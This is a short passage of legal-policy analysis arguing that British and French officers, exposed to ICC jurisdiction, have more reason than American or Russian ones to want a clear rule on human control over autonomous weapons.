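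After the trials at Nuremberg and Tokyo, no international court could try a leader for aggression until July 2018, so a government lost nothing by rejecting a definition. Rejecting a rule on autonomous weapons does not protect a government's officers in the same way, because the ICC can already try a British or French officer for a war crime committed with such a weapon. Without a specific rule, the officer has to guess how much control over the weapon the judges will expect. A clear standard would help him show that he had done enough. British and French generals therefore have a reason to want a rule, which their prime ministers did not have in the case of aggression. American and Russian generals have less reason, because their governments intend to keep them out of the court's reach.
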